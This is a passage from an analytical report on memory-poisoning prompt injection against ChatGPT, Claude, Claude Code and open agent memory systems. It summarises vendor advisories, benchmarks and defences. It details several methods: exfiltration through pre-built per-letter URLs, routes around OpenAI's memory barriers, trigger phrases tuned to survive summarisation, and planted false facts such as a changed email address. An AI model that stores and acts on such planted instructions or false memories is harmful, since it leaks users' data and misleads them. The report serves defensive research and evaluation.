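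Tenable got the data out through links from Bing's search results, which forward the user to another site. url_safe allowed these links because it allowed any link to Bing. The researchers had Bing list one page for each letter of the alphabet. ChatGPT could then spell out a stolen word by loading the matching links in order.

An attacker could do this just by leaving a comment on someone else's website. Tenable also showed that a suitable web page could hijack ChatGPT's answer when a user asked a question that led ChatGPT to search the web. Several of Tenable's attacks still worked on GPT-5, but it showed the memory attack only on the older GPT-4o.

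Tenable says it worked with OpenAI to fix some of the flaws, but doesn't specify which. Its advisory on the memory attack, *OpenAI ChatGPT "Command Memories" Injection via SearchGPT*, rates the severity as medium and lists the flaw as unpatched. Tenable asked for an update six times, with no reply recorded. The advisory's timeline ends in March 2025, so OpenAI may have fixed the flaw since. The advisory's medium rating is also more restrained than the blog post, which emphasises that hundreds of millions of people could be vulnerable.

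### ZombieAgent

According to *ZombieAgent*, which the security company Radware published in January 2026, OpenAI had put two barriers around memory by September 2025. ChatGPT couldn't use memory in a chat where it used a connected app such as Gmail, and it wouldn't open an outsider's web address stored in a memory. The first barrier is close to the fixed rule that Rehberger had looked for in 2024 and not found. It should block his attack through a connected Google Doc, as well as the planting by email that Zenity, another security company, said in August 2025 it had achieved.

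Radware found a way around each barrier. ChatGPT couldn't use memory after using a connected app, but the reverse order was allowed. ChatGPT could also still save memories from an ordinary uploaded file.

The attacker sends the victim a file, and the victim shares it with ChatGPT. ChatGPT then stores two rules in its memory. One is to look for an email with a certain subject line whenever the user sends a message, and to follow the instructions in it. The other is to save any sensitive information the user mentions. The web addresses are in the email rather than the memory, so the second barrier has nothing to block.

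OpenAI had also stopped ChatGPT from altering web addresses, so that it couldn't add stolen data to the end of one. Radware's email therefore supplied a ready-made address for each letter and digit, and ChatGPT opened the ones that spelled out the data, one after another. A sixteen-digit card number would take sixteen requests. ChatGPT made the requests from OpenAI's servers, rather than the user's device, before it answered the user.

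Radware also tried a version of the attack that involved no theft. It changed the medical history in ChatGPT's memory of a user, and ChatGPT gave harmful medical advice as a result.

Radware first reported these problems on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed them on 16 December. Particle.news, a news aggregator, reports that OpenAI restricted ChatGPT from opening links from emails, which would again close the outbound channel. Radware doesn't say whether a file can still plant a memory.

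Radware's marketing of ZombieAgent is more dramatic than its findings. In its press release, Radware (2026) called ZombieAgent a "zero-click" vulnerability that could drive a "worm-like" campaign. The zero-click attack is a one-time theft by email that happens when the user asks ChatGPT to do something in Gmail, but to plant a memory, the attacker needs the victim to share a malicious file. In the worm-like campaign, ChatGPT collects addresses from the inbox, but the attacker's own server sends the new emails. Radware also told OpenAI that one version succeeded 100% of the time, but didn't state how many times it had tried.

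It isn't clear how much of this applies to ChatGPT's current memory. The system OpenAI launched in June 2026 can draw directly on a connected Gmail account, so a rule that kept connected apps separate from memory may no longer be in place.

### Claude

Claude was harder to fool when Rehberger tested it in spring 2026. In *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)*, he says that most well-known attacks no longer worked on Anthropic's recent Opus models. He succeeded with a puzzle whose solution was a "fact" about the user. He had ChatGPT draw the puzzle as an image with dark text on a black background, then gave the image to Claude Opus 4.7 on a new account and asked for an analysis.

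Claude solved the puzzle and saved four entries, including that the user's name was Neo and that he was a NASA astronaut. The system would then supply these entries to every later conversation. Rehberger repeated the test ten times. Claude either recognised a possible attack or questioned whether it should save such things every time, but still stored the false information in five of the tests.

All the entries were facts rather than instructions. In its directions for the memory tool, Anthropic told Claude never to store commands word for word, and Rehberger found it harder to plant instructions in a reasoning model like Opus. This makes attacks like SpAIware more difficult, because they depend on an instruction that stays in memory. But a false fact can still do harm. If an assistant's memory wrongly lists a user as having no allergies, the assistant might suggest a meal the user is allergic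 to.

Rehberger had reported the problem in March 2026, and Anthropic closed the report as a safety issue, nearly the same label OpenAI had used two years earlier. Anthropic encouraged him to write to a different address, but he did so and got no reply. He ran his test before Claude's memory changed to individual entries in July 2026, so the success rate may be different now.

Anthropic made a change after a 2026 report from Cisco about Claude Code, its assistant for programmers. Claude Code keeps notes in files on the user's computer. In Cisco's attack, the user asks Claude to set up a software project and accepts its offer to install the packages the project needs. One package runs a script that overwrites the notes for every project and changes the settings so that the attacker's text reaches Claude with each message. When the researchers later asked where to store a secret key, Claude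 recommended putting it in the shared source code and gave no warning.

Here, as in LayerX's attack, the model did not save the memory itself. The attacker's program was already running on the victim's computer and could probably have stolen the key directly. Using memory made the bad advice persist and come from an assistant the victim trusted. Getting a coding assistant to corrupt its own notes is harder, as *Bad Memory* found with Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's equivalent.

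In version 2.1.50, Anthropic moved the user's memories out of the system prompt, the part of the context with the most authority. But it told Cisco that it regards anything running under the user's account as trusted, and that users are responsible for checking the software they install.

### Companies that want to be remembered

In February 2026 Microsoft published evidence that outsiders were trying to plant memories in ordinary users' assistants. Over 60 days, its researchers examined links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic. They found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, meant to influence what an assistant remembers.

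The prompts were inside pre-filled links with labels like "Summarize with AI". A typical prompt contained instructions to summarize the page, as the user expected, and then to remember the company as a trusted source. The most aggressive included a whole paragraph of advertising copy for the assistant to store. Several promoted health or financial sites, and one came from a security company.

Microsoft found only real businesses behind the prompts, and no criminals. It traced the practice to free tools that generate such buttons. Their makers advertise the tools as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs", where SEO (search engine optimisation) means adjusting a website so that it ranks higher in search results. The tools are as easy to install as any website plugin, so a marketing department could use one without thinking of it as an attack.

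This method is technically much simpler than Rehberger's or Tenable's. Because the prompt arrives as the user's own message, a filter that scans web pages for instructions might not catch it. Tenable found in 2025 that ChatGPT submitted such a prompt automatically after a single click.

The study counts attempts. Microsoft doesn't report how many people received the links, how many clicked them, or how many assistants saved anything, so the number of successes is unknown. Its only example of a promotional entry in an assistant's memory is an illustration with a made-up website. It says the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. The 50 prompts could have produced thousands of planted memories or almost none. The count probably understates the number of attempts, because the researchers looked at links in emails and most such buttons are presumably on websites.

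Microsoft says its own assistant, Copilot, has several protections against these prompts. In multiple cases, Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Giri, a hobbyist who tested several assistants, lists Gemini and Copilot as no longer accepting pre-filled links, Claude as warning the user, and ChatGPT as vulnerable. Those tests are informal and undated, and in Giri's version the user still has to press send.

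### Has anyone been harmed?

The clearest claim that criminals have used a memory attack is weakly supported. The summary of OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, states that data thefts occurred before OpenAI's fix. But an AI system wrote that summary, and Radware's technical post describes only Radware's own tests.

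Later coverage has mostly repeated the warning. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* described a hypothetical scenario from the security company Forcepoint, in which an assistant reads hidden text on a travel page and, a month later, sends a stranded passenger to a bogus booking service. In November, O'Flaherty's (2026) *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* still presented the technique as something researchers warn about.

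None of the attack reports from Rehberger, the security companies or Microsoft identifies a user harmed by a planted memory. This is some evidence that such attacks are rare, since the methods have been public since 2024 and criminals usually adopt methods that make money. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because victims would have trouble recognising what had happened. Someone whose assistant recommends a mediocre accounting program in June has little reason to connect the recommendation with a button they clicked in April.

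## Does one injection become a lasting compromise?

One injection can become a lasting compromise, at least in laboratory experiments, where a single poisoned tool result has changed what an AI agent did more than thirty sessions later. The share of later tasks affected ranges from zero to nearly half, depending on the model, the memory system and whether the user returns to the subject of the planted memory.

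The researchers counted sessions rather than days, so converting their results to weeks depends on how often someone uses the assistant. For someone who opens two sessions a day, the longest test, which ran for 60 sessions, would cover a month.

### 700 poisoned documents

Pulipaka and colleagues published the most detailed test of how a false memory is written, retrieved and used in May 2026. The attacker in their test controls only a document that the user asks about, which contains an instruction to store the false memory. The attacker can't read or edit the memory bank, doesn't know how the system retrieves memories, and takes no part in later sessions.

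The researchers wanted one wording that would work with any document and any false memory, so that an attacker could reuse it instead of writing a new attack for each victim. They had a language model propose wordings, test them on a smaller model, criticise the failures and try again. About 200 rounds produced 30 good candidates, and the researchers chose the best one through trials on two Claude models. Another program rephrased each false memory, keeping its meaning, so that its embedding was closer to those of questions a user might ask later.

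Tests of the attack used 700 pairs, each consisting of a document and a false memory. The documents came from 15 sources, including court rulings, patents, emails and computer code. In 500 pairs, the false memory was about the user's preferences, beliefs or circumstances, such as preferring Pepsi to Coca-Cola or having type 2 diabetes. In the other 200, it was meant to change what an agent does with its tools. For example, one false memory was that the user wants a liability clause left out of job offer letters.

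Pulipaka and colleagues tested the three steps separately. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the 200 action memories, too few to show what the model does with such memories later. (The 15 seem to include successes with any of several wordings, since the main wording alone succeeded 13 times.) So for the later steps, the researchers gave every model the same 400 false memories, whether or not it would have stored them itself.

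The table gives each model's results as percentages. The write columns are for models that save memories themselves with a memory tool. The use and end-to-end columns cover only later sessions on a subject related to the false memory.

| Model | Write: behaviour | Write: action | Use: behaviour | Use: action | End to end: behaviour | End to end: action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 97.0 | 42 | 83 | 41.0 | 63.0 |
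| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 91.5 | 54 | 79 | 58.0 | 65.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 6.5 | 69 | 60 | 52.0 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 67.0 | 83 | 89 | 73.9 | 60.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 81.0 | 78 | 82 | 69.0 | 66.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 88.5 | 85 | 80 | not given | not given |

### Writing is easy for most models

GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in 99.8% of the behaviour tests, but the result depended heavily on the injection's wording. With an older trick, a fake customer review added to the document, GPT-5.5 stored the memory only 4.2% of the time, while DeepSeek still stored it 79% of the time.

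Write rates usually fell when a separate memory manager did the writing, to 75.0% for GPT-5.5 and 13.6% for Claude on the behaviour tests. In that arrangement, the false claim is saved only if the assistant repeats it in its reply and the manager then selects it.

When Claude stored nothing, it often told the user that the document contained a hidden instruction and that it wouldn't follow it. It did this in 42% of the behaviour tests and 61% of the action tests in which the attack failed. The other models mostly answered the user's question without mentioning the instruction, so the user wouldn't have known about the attempt. But when Claude did fall for the attack, it just said that it had saved the memory and carried on.

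These rates depend on the setup as well as the model. GPT-5.5 stored fewer false memories when it received documents and memory tools in the style of Claude or Gemini. Claude still resisted most action memories in more permissive setups, which suggests that its resistance comes partly from training.

The figures for action memories are less certain than their decimal places suggest. In the table of end-to-end results, GPT-5.4's write rate for these memories is about 80% instead of 97%, and Claude's is 3% instead of 6.5%.

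### Retrieval and use depend on the subject

Half of the later sessions covered a subject related to the false memory, and half did not. In the main test, a separate model chose which memories to put in the context. It retrieved the false memory in 90–98% of the related sessions, but in only 3–18% of the unrelated ones.

Embedding search was less selective with action memories. Even when it fetched only the five nearest of 40 to 60 entries, it returned the false action memory in at least 98% of unrelated sessions. Pulipaka and colleagues say this happens because these memories resemble the requests people make to agents. For instance, a supposed rule about how to prepare documents looks relevant to a lot of office work.

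The researchers then measured use, meaning how often the model acted on a false memory that was already in its context. Their tables show that Claude used the planted action memories in 60% of related sessions and Gemini in 89%, while retrieval ranged from 94% to 98%. In unrelated sessions, use fell to between 6% and 17%. The abstract correctly reports the 60–89% range for agents as the rate of use after retrieval, but omits that it applies only to related sessions. The introduction wrongly calls it the rate of retrieval.

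For ordinary conversations, use was defined broadly. A language model graded the false memory's influence from 1 (none) to 4, and any grade above 1 counted. The memory had some influence on Claude in 35.5% of related and unrelated conversations combined, and a strong influence in 22.5%. The grader agreed substantially with human annotators, though less closely than in the agent tests, where it matched them 97.5% of the time.

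Instructions to leak data were relatively hard to plant in a model's memory, but once one was in the context, every model acted on it more often than on any other kind of instruction, from 44% of the time for Claude to 67% for Gemini. This may be because an instruction to upload files to an outside address looks odd at the bottom of a patent but can pass for normal procedure among notes on how the user works.

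### All three steps together

Multiplying the three rates gives the share of attacks that succeed from start to finish. In the related conversations, GPT-5.5 wrote the false memory every time. The manager then retrieved it 95% of the time, and the model used it in 61.1% of those cases, so the attack worked in about 58% of tests. (The researchers measured these rates separately for this calculation, which is why they differ a little from the earlier columns of the table.)

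Across five models, the end-to-end figure in related sessions was 41.0–73.9% for conversations and 3.0–66.0% for agents. In unrelated sessions, it was at most 1% for conversations and 5% for agents.

A model that stores less injected content isn't necessarily safer overall. Claude stored far fewer false preferences and beliefs than GPT-5.4, but the complete attack succeeded more often on Claude (52% against 41%) because GPT-5.4 more often ignored what it had stored.

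How often the attack succeeds end to end also depends on how often the user returns to the subject, which the experiment doesn't measure. With GPT-5.5, the attack worked in 58% of related conversations and none of the unrelated ones. If a user discusses the subject in one conversation out of ten, the attack would work in about 6% of all their conversations. A false memory about a favourite soft drink may go unused for a long time, while one about how to send email could matter every day.

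### How close was this to the real products?

Pulipaka and colleagues tried to copy how each company's assistant presents documents and memories, but they relied partly on leaked or reconstructed system prompts. They ran the agent tests in a simulated environment built with OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, not in ChatGPT's or Claude's own agent products. In the main test, the model GPT-OSS-20B selected memories in place of the companies' own retrieval systems.

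They also tried some attacks by hand on the public websites. ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 and Claude with Sonnet 4.6 each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi stored it in 22 of 25. These counts can't serve as success rates, because the researchers had picked attacks that already worked in the laboratory, but they show that such attacks can also get false memories stored in the real products. The researchers didn't check what happened to these memories in later sessions.

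The products have changed since the study. One of its arrangements put every stored memory into the context, which resembles ChatGPT's old list of notes, but dreaming replaced that list as the main system a month after the paper appeared. Claude's topic files also came after the paper. The experiment can't show whether a background process that weighs many conversations would discard a claim that appears in only one of them or fold it into a summary, where the user is less likely to spot it.

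### Does the effect last?

Each test by Pulipaka and colleagues involved one later session. *MemoryDojo*, the November 2026 benchmark from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and Microsoft, tests an agent over up to 60 sessions, each with one task, such as creating a calendar event, paying a bill or comparing rental cars.

The benchmark has 155 of these sequences, called trajectories. In 93 of them, all the tasks come from one area: office work, travel, banking or the messaging service Slack. Another 31 mix the four areas. The last 31 repeat the mixed tasks, but first load the memory with about 48 old conversations, so the planted entry competes with more entries.

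The attacker adds text to the result of one tool call, normally in the first session, and does nothing more. The text is meant to make the agent do something specific in later sessions, such as transferring $10 to a certain account or recommending a certain hotel. The researchers tested a basic wording and one that a second model had improved by trial and error for each memory system.

The comparison covered five open-source memory systems, all using GPT-5.6 Luna. The table shows the percentage of later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. The last two columns appear to use the tuned wording as well.

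| Memory system | What it stores | One area, basic wording | One area, tuned wording | Mixed areas | Mixed areas after old conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes on each session | 21.0 | 44.0 | 8.2 | 4.7 |
| Graphiti | A network of facts | 7.8 | 9.3 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Letta | A core that is always in context, plus searchable archives | 15.3 | 46.3 | 14.3 | 0.0 |
| Mem0 | Facts extracted from each session | 7.9 | 21.0 | 6.4 | 2.6 |
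| Memora | Facts linked to the original sessions | 20.4 | 29.8 | 8.4 | 5.3 |

These differences arise mostly after the text is stored. Every system except Mem0 stored some form of the basic text at least 97% of the time, but Graphiti retrieved it in only a third of later tasks, compared with nine tenths for A-MEM. In one banking run, Graphiti stored the attacker's text word for word, but its search returned only short facts extracted from the session, which left out the instruction. Mem0 stored the basic text in 61% of runs, perhaps because it reduces each session to facts and drops some of the rest.

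Retrieval alone didn't determine the outcome either. With the basic wording, agents acted on the planted text in at most a quarter of the tasks where the system retrieved it. Tuning raised that share from 24% to 64% for Letta.

### Persistence and propagation

A planted memory can last in two ways. *Persistence* means the original entry survives and the system retrieves it again. *Propagation* means that in later sessions the system copies the entry's content into new entries or into old ones that used to be harmless.

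Suppose the agent's memory contains a false entry stating that the user wants $10 sent to a certain account with every payment. The agent retrieves it while paying the rent and sends the $10. The memory system then records the session, including the extra transfer. This creates a second entry that comes from a genuine task and presents the transfer as something this user does. The benchmark leaves retrieved memories out of the record it gives the memory system, so the system can't simply copy an old entry. The content can reach a new entry only through something the agent said or did.

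With the basic wording, planted content reached the agent mainly because the original entry persisted. In 60–82% of the sessions where a system retrieved planted content, depending on the system, it found only that entry. Tuning lowered that range to 37–63%, and more of the retrievals then included copies. Even then, no more than 18% found copies without the original. In those sessions, the planted content would have reached the agent even if the user had deleted the original entry.

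### Fading and crowding

The effect usually weakened over time. In the mixed trajectories, four of the five systems misled the agent less often after the thirtieth session following the injection than in the first ten. Letta's rate stayed at about 15%. Its core memory is always in the context, so an entry stored there doesn't have to be retrieved by a search each time.

After the researchers loaded the old conversations into memory, the effect shrank in every system and disappeared in Letta, probably because the planted text no longer made it into the core. Inserting the tuned text halfway through a trajectory also lowered Letta's figure the most, from 46.3% to 6.7%, and barely changed Mem0's. So a new user's assistant, with its empty memory, may be easier to compromise for a long time than one that someone has used for a year.

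Even a low rate per task matters, because the risk accumulates over many tasks and a single unauthorised payment is already a serious failure. With Memora, the agent did what the attacker wanted in only 5.3% of later tasks after the old conversations, but it did so at least once in 45% of trajectories.

### Agents that remember more are easier to poison

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, in 3,240 test cases. (This isn't the Dash whose team counted ChatGPT's saved memories.) On average, OpenClaw stored the attacker's content in 34% of cases and Hermes in 67%. Once stored, the content influenced a related later session 17% of the time in OpenClaw and 65% in Hermes.

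Hermes saves memories more freely than OpenClaw. The difference is clearest for false facts that contain no instruction, such as a made-up company policy about where to enter a password. Hermes stored 65% of these and OpenClaw stored 8%. Hermes also puts its memory into the context at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the model decides to search for them.

Multiplying the write and influence rates for each type of attack gives success rates of about 0.5–9% for OpenClaw and 26–70% for Hermes. The agent's design can therefore matter as much as the choice of model. The test was somewhat artificial because the researchers often supplied emails and web pages as labelled blocks of text instead of having the agent fetch them.

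*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, July 2026) studies an office assistant that reads incoming email automatically, so the victim doesn't have to open anything. In one scenario, an email states that a colleague has a new address. The assistant stores the address and, when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, sends the message to the attacker.

Across five memory systems and four models, the attacker's content entered memory about 98% of the time and changed later behaviour about 60% of the time. The first figure is high because most of these systems save nearly everything they receive. The second was measured using requests that the researchers had matched to the attack, with only one simulated working week in memory. The scenario is still realistic, because people do change their email addresses and a message saying so contains no suspicious command.

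### Surviving summaries and rewriting

Earlier attacks assumed more access or had a narrower scope. AgentPoison (2024) assumed that the attacker could write directly to the memory database. MINJA (2025) needed only ordinary conversation with the agent, but required a separate poisoned text for each question it targeted.

*MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that both attacks often fail when a memory system selects and rewrites what it stores. The paper's own attack links a trigger phrase to the false claim in a single sentence, so that the system keeps them together. It also makes the phrase look like a name, because summaries tend to preserve names. This attack succeeded in 77–95% of tests on three such systems, each already holding 2,000 genuine memories.

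After 40 rounds of harmless conversation, the attack still worked 92% of the time in a memory that merges old entries, 95% in one that updates them and 90% in one that forgets some of them. This is strong evidence that routine memory maintenance doesn't reliably remove a planted memory. But the attack needs the trigger phrase to appear in a later request, so the attacker has to get the phrase in front of the agent again or guess what the user will type.

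Wang and colleagues also found that a model can rarely store malicious memories yet often act on those already stored. When a separate program wrote the memories and Claude Opus 4.6 only answered questions, the attack succeeded 88% of the time. In Hermes, where the model also chose what to store, the attack succeeded 12% of the time with Claude, 71% with GPT-5.4 and 100% with three other models. The two set-ups differ in other ways, but Pulipaka and colleagues found a similar pattern. In their tests, Claude rarely stored an action memory but, in related sessions, acted on 60% of those the researchers placed in its context.

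### A worked example

The effect of memory on the total harm is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose that a poisoned document has a 0.3 chance of causing a memory write. In each later session, the system has a 0.2 chance of retrieving the entry, and the model then has a 0.6 chance of using it. The user opens 50 more sessions, which are independent of one another, and the entry stays in memory throughout. The average number of affected sessions is:

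0.3 × 50 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 1.8

An ordinary injection with the same 0.3 chance of success affects 0.3 sessions on average, because it ends with its own session. Memory multiplies the damage by six, and an injection stored in memory overtakes the ordinary one at the ninth later session.

However, the chance that the user suffers any harm has hardly changed. A stored entry has no effect in a given session with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.88, so the chance of at least one affected session is 0.3 × (1 − 0.88⁵⁰), or just under 0.3. On average, the entry is stored for 30 users out of 100, who have six affected sessions each, while the other 70 are unaffected.

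The advantage can vanish quickly, as these variations on the example show:

| Change to the example | Average number of affected sessions |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 |
| The subject rarely comes up, so the chance of retrieval is 0.02 | 0.18 |
| The system has a 10% chance of overwriting the entry after each later session | 0.36 |
| The user deletes the entry after five later sessions | 0.18 |

Planting a memory does less damage than an ordinary injection in two of these cases, and only slightly more in the case of overwriting.

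*MemoryDojo* provides measured data for the same comparison. The trajectories that stay in one area have an average of 7.6 sessions after the first. With the tuned wording and Letta, the agent did what the attacker wanted in an average of 0.26 first sessions and 3.5 later sessions per trajectory. With Graphiti, the figures were 0.04 and 0.7. After the old conversations, with about 21 later sessions per trajectory, the figures were 0.2 and 1.1 with Memora, while Letta had no affected later sessions. Memory therefore multiplied the damage in most of these tests, but not all.

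The assumption of independence fits less well. If each of Letta's later sessions had independently had a 46% chance of going wrong, nearly every trajectory of ordinary length would have contained at least one affected session. Only about half did, and those had seven each on average. This clustering leaves the average rate unchanged but distributes the harm unevenly, so some users would be unaffected while others would have an assistant that misbehaves in almost every session.

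### Why not just inject again?

An attacker who can fool an assistant once can presumably do it again, so it isn't obvious that planting a memory is worth the effort. In the worked example, a new injection has a 0.3 chance of working in its session, while the planted memory has a 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.036 chance of working in each later one. On average, six separate injections would do as much damage as the memory does in 50 sessions. An attacker who could put a new poisoned document into all 50 would affect an average of 15 of them.

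*MemoryDojo* partly supports this objection. With the basic wording, the injected text worked in 21–25% of the sessions where it first appeared but in only 8–21% of later ones, and the immediate rate was higher for all five memory systems. With the tuned wording, the later rate was higher for all five, but this comparison isn't fair because the researchers had tuned the text for its later effects and not its immediate one. Neither this benchmark nor the experiments by Pulipaka and colleagues included repeated injections. Torres and colleagues report that their attack had a greater impact than ordinary prompt injection on the agents they tested.

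The objection also assumes that the attacker can reach every session. Someone who clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a company's website may never visit that site again. When they later ask for advice about a mortgage, no outside document is open, so the company has no way to inject anything. But a memory planted earlier can still be present in the new conversation, as happened in Rehberger's SpAIware attack.

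Memory also helps the attacker with timing. In the scenario with the changed email address, the false address has to be in the context when the user asks the assistant to write to the colleague. If the attacker sends a second email an hour earlier, the address gets into the context only if the assistant happens to search the inbox. Memory retrieval puts it there because the request is about that colleague.

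Each new injection also has to get past any protection the developer has since added. When one of Rehberger's injections stopped working in July 2024, he had to find another. A memory planted before then would presumably have remained, since blocking new writes doesn't delete existing entries.

The objection is strongest for attackers with regular access, such as a member of a shared workspace or someone whose emails the assistant reads every day. They can inject repeatedly, so they may not need memory. But they can also use memory as well, and plant the entry again whenever the user deletes it.

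## Can a planted memory be prevented, noticed or removed?

Developers can block most planted memories, at least in tests, but a method that protects one model may fail on another. Noticing a planted memory is harder, because assistants don't tell users about every entry they save. A user who finds a false entry in ChatGPT can remove it, but may have to look in up to five places.

### Blocking the write

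The bluntest defence is to stop the assistant saving anything once a session contains outside material. Ordinary software can enforce this, so the block holds even if a cleverly worded document misleads the model. Anthropic has a similar rule for chats that use linked bank accounts, though for privacy. OpenAI had a partial version in 2025, when ChatGPT couldn't use memory after using a connected app, but Radware got around it with an uploaded file. A complete rule would have to cover files, web pages and emails, as well as any background process that reads the chat later.

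The 2026 papers that tested defences didn't measure a hard block of this kind. The inconvenience would depend on how people use the assistant. The user whose name ChatGPT took from an uploaded file would only have to type their name in another chat, but someone who mostly discusses documents would have an assistant that remembers very little.

Asking the user to confirm each entry would preserve more useful memories. However, Rehberger's attack on Gemini worked by getting the user to say "yes" to a different question. Dash and colleagues tested this kind of delayed trigger on OpenClaw and Hermes. OpenClaw stored the attacker's content in 68% of cases, its highest rate for any attack, and Hermes stored it in 76%. A safer design would use a button outside the conversation and show the exact text about to be saved.

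Confirming entries needn't be much work for users when each memory is a separate note. In the donated ChatGPT records, the 65 people with saved memories had about 32 of these notes each. Users would have far more to approve if a background process kept revising a summary.

### Warnings in the prompt

Pulipaka and colleagues tried four ways of telling a model to be careful:

- A short warning in the system prompt tells the model to treat instructions in documents as data, and not to update memory from a document unless the user confirms.
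- A long warning does the same job in more detail. A language model revised it over many rounds, using examples of attacks that got through and genuine requests that the warning had blocked.
- Markers around the document label it as untrusted, and a reminder follows it.
- The last defence combines the short warning with the markers.

The researchers tested each defence against their original attack and an adapted one, which they developed by repeating their search with the defended prompts. The table shows how often, as a percentage, each model stored a false preference, belief or personal detail. In cells with two figures, the first is for the original attack and the second for the adapted one.

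| Model | No defence | Short warning | Long warning | Markers | Short warning and markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 96.8 / 93.2 | 0.0 / 2.6 | 69.6 / 84.0 | 16.0 / 26.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 94.6 / 90.4 | 1.2 / 15.2 | 4.6 / 4.8 | 1.8 / 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 21.0 / 6.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.2 |
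| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 86.6 / 98.8 | 6.2 / 64.6 | 4.8 / 3.2 | 3.4 / 3.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 89.4 / 96.6 | 0.4 / 25.2 | 78.8 / 67.4 | 68.2 / 56.4 |

The short warning stopped every attack on Gemini but hardly any on GPT-5.4. (The Gemini figures come from tests with a simple memory tool the researchers wrote themselves, because they couldn't find a description of Google's.) The long warning worked very well against the original attack on all six models, but the adapted attack raised the success rate on Kimi back up to 64.6%, even though the researchers had developed the warning partly on Kimi's previous version. Markers still worked on Kimi, but DeepSeek stored most of the false memories despite them. For DeepSeek under the long warning, the paper's text gives 21.8%, while its tables give 25.2%.

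For every model except DeepSeek, at least one of the four defences kept the adapted attack at or below 3%. A company protecting only its own model could therefore choose the defence that suits that model, but choosing is harder for software that lets customers switch between models. The adapted attack assumes that the attacker knows what the defended prompt looks like, but system prompts often leak, and Pulipaka and colleagues relied on leaked ones.

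To test whether the warnings interfered with legitimate requests, the researchers gave the models 70 direct requests to remember something, with each of the two warnings. The models saved an entry 99.9% of the time, and the content matched the request 95% of the time. Some mismatches were harmless omissions, but DeepSeek sometimes invented a name for the user.

That test was easy, because every message asked the model to remember something and none came with a document. The long warning allows a save only when the user's typed message explicitly requests one. In the donated ChatGPT records, 4% of entries followed such a request, so a model that fully obeyed the warning would stop saving most of what ChatGPT used to save, and the test couldn't detect that loss. The long warning also tells the model not to mention the injection, so the user wouldn't learn that anyone had tried to plant a memory.

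### Filtering documents

A filter checks incoming material before the assistant reads it. Pulipaka and colleagues had small open models look for hidden instructions in documents and mark where each one began and ended, so that software could remove it and keep the rest. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, flagged at least 99.9% of the poisoned documents and no clean ones. It located the instruction in 96–99% of the poisoned documents, while two smaller versions of Gemma did so only 34–60% of the time.

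Those attacks came from 20 templates, all of which contained an explicit instruction. Filters do much worse when the attacker just states something false, like the made-up policy about where to enter a password. Such a statement contains no command, and an assistant may store it because it looks like useful information about the workplace.

Dash and colleagues tested four existing prompt injection filters on both kinds of attack. PromptArmor, which uses a large language model to inspect the text, did best overall. It caught 84% of the attacks with recognisable patterns but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary content, and it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless inputs. DataFilter caught 23% of attacks overall and wrongly flagged 53% of harmless inputs. Adapting PromptArmor to memory poisoning didn't help, and retraining another filter, PIGuard, raised its detection rate only from 38% to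 48%, with more false alarms.

Torres and colleagues found an even larger gap. PromptArmor, this time using ChatGPT, detected 85% of emails that gave orders but only 6% of those that made polite requests or stated false facts. DataFilter detected neither kind.

Even a low false-alarm rate can be a nuisance. Suppose one document in 10,000 is poisoned. A filter that catches two thirds of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of clean documents would raise about 150 false alarms for every attack it caught. That might be acceptable if the assistant only declined to save memories from flagged documents, but if it refused to read them, users would soon want to turn the filter off.

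### Controlling what gets saved

When a separate program writes the memories, the developer can keep the document away from that program. Pulipaka and colleagues did this with their memory manager. When they gave five managers the same replies from six assistants, Claude Haiku 4.5 saved the attacker's claim in 24% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 64%. The more cautious managers often saved nothing in borderline cases, so they might also miss more genuine preferences, but this comparison didn't measure that.

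If the system recorded each entry's source, or *provenance*, it could treat a stranger's claims differently from the user's own. Ideally, ordinary software would record this as text enters the session, because a model reading text from several sources can't reliably tell afterwards which text came from which source. Dash and colleagues recommend recording provenance and keeping untrusted sources separate, but they tested neither.

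Torres and colleagues did test a system that takes an entry's source into account. Their AM-Sentry has three levels of strictness, and the middle one is simple enough to work through by hand. A language model gives each proposed memory four scores from 0 to 1, and the system calculates:

usefulness = 0.6 × future use + 0.4 × reliability

risk = type × (1 − origin)

The origin score is 1 for the user's statements, 0.8 for an email from inside the organisation, 0.5 for one from a client and 0.2 for one from an untrusted sender. The type score is 1 for an instruction, 0.7 for a workflow, 0.1 for contact information and 0 for a fact. The system saves the entry if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its risk is below 0.6.

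If an untrusted sender tells the assistant to copy an outside address into every email, the risk is 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, so the system rejects the entry. If the same instruction comes from a client's address, the risk is 0.5 and the entry can pass. If the untrusted sender instead states that a colleague has a new address, the risk is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. With a top score for future use and zero for reliability, the entry's usefulness is 0.6, and the system saves it.

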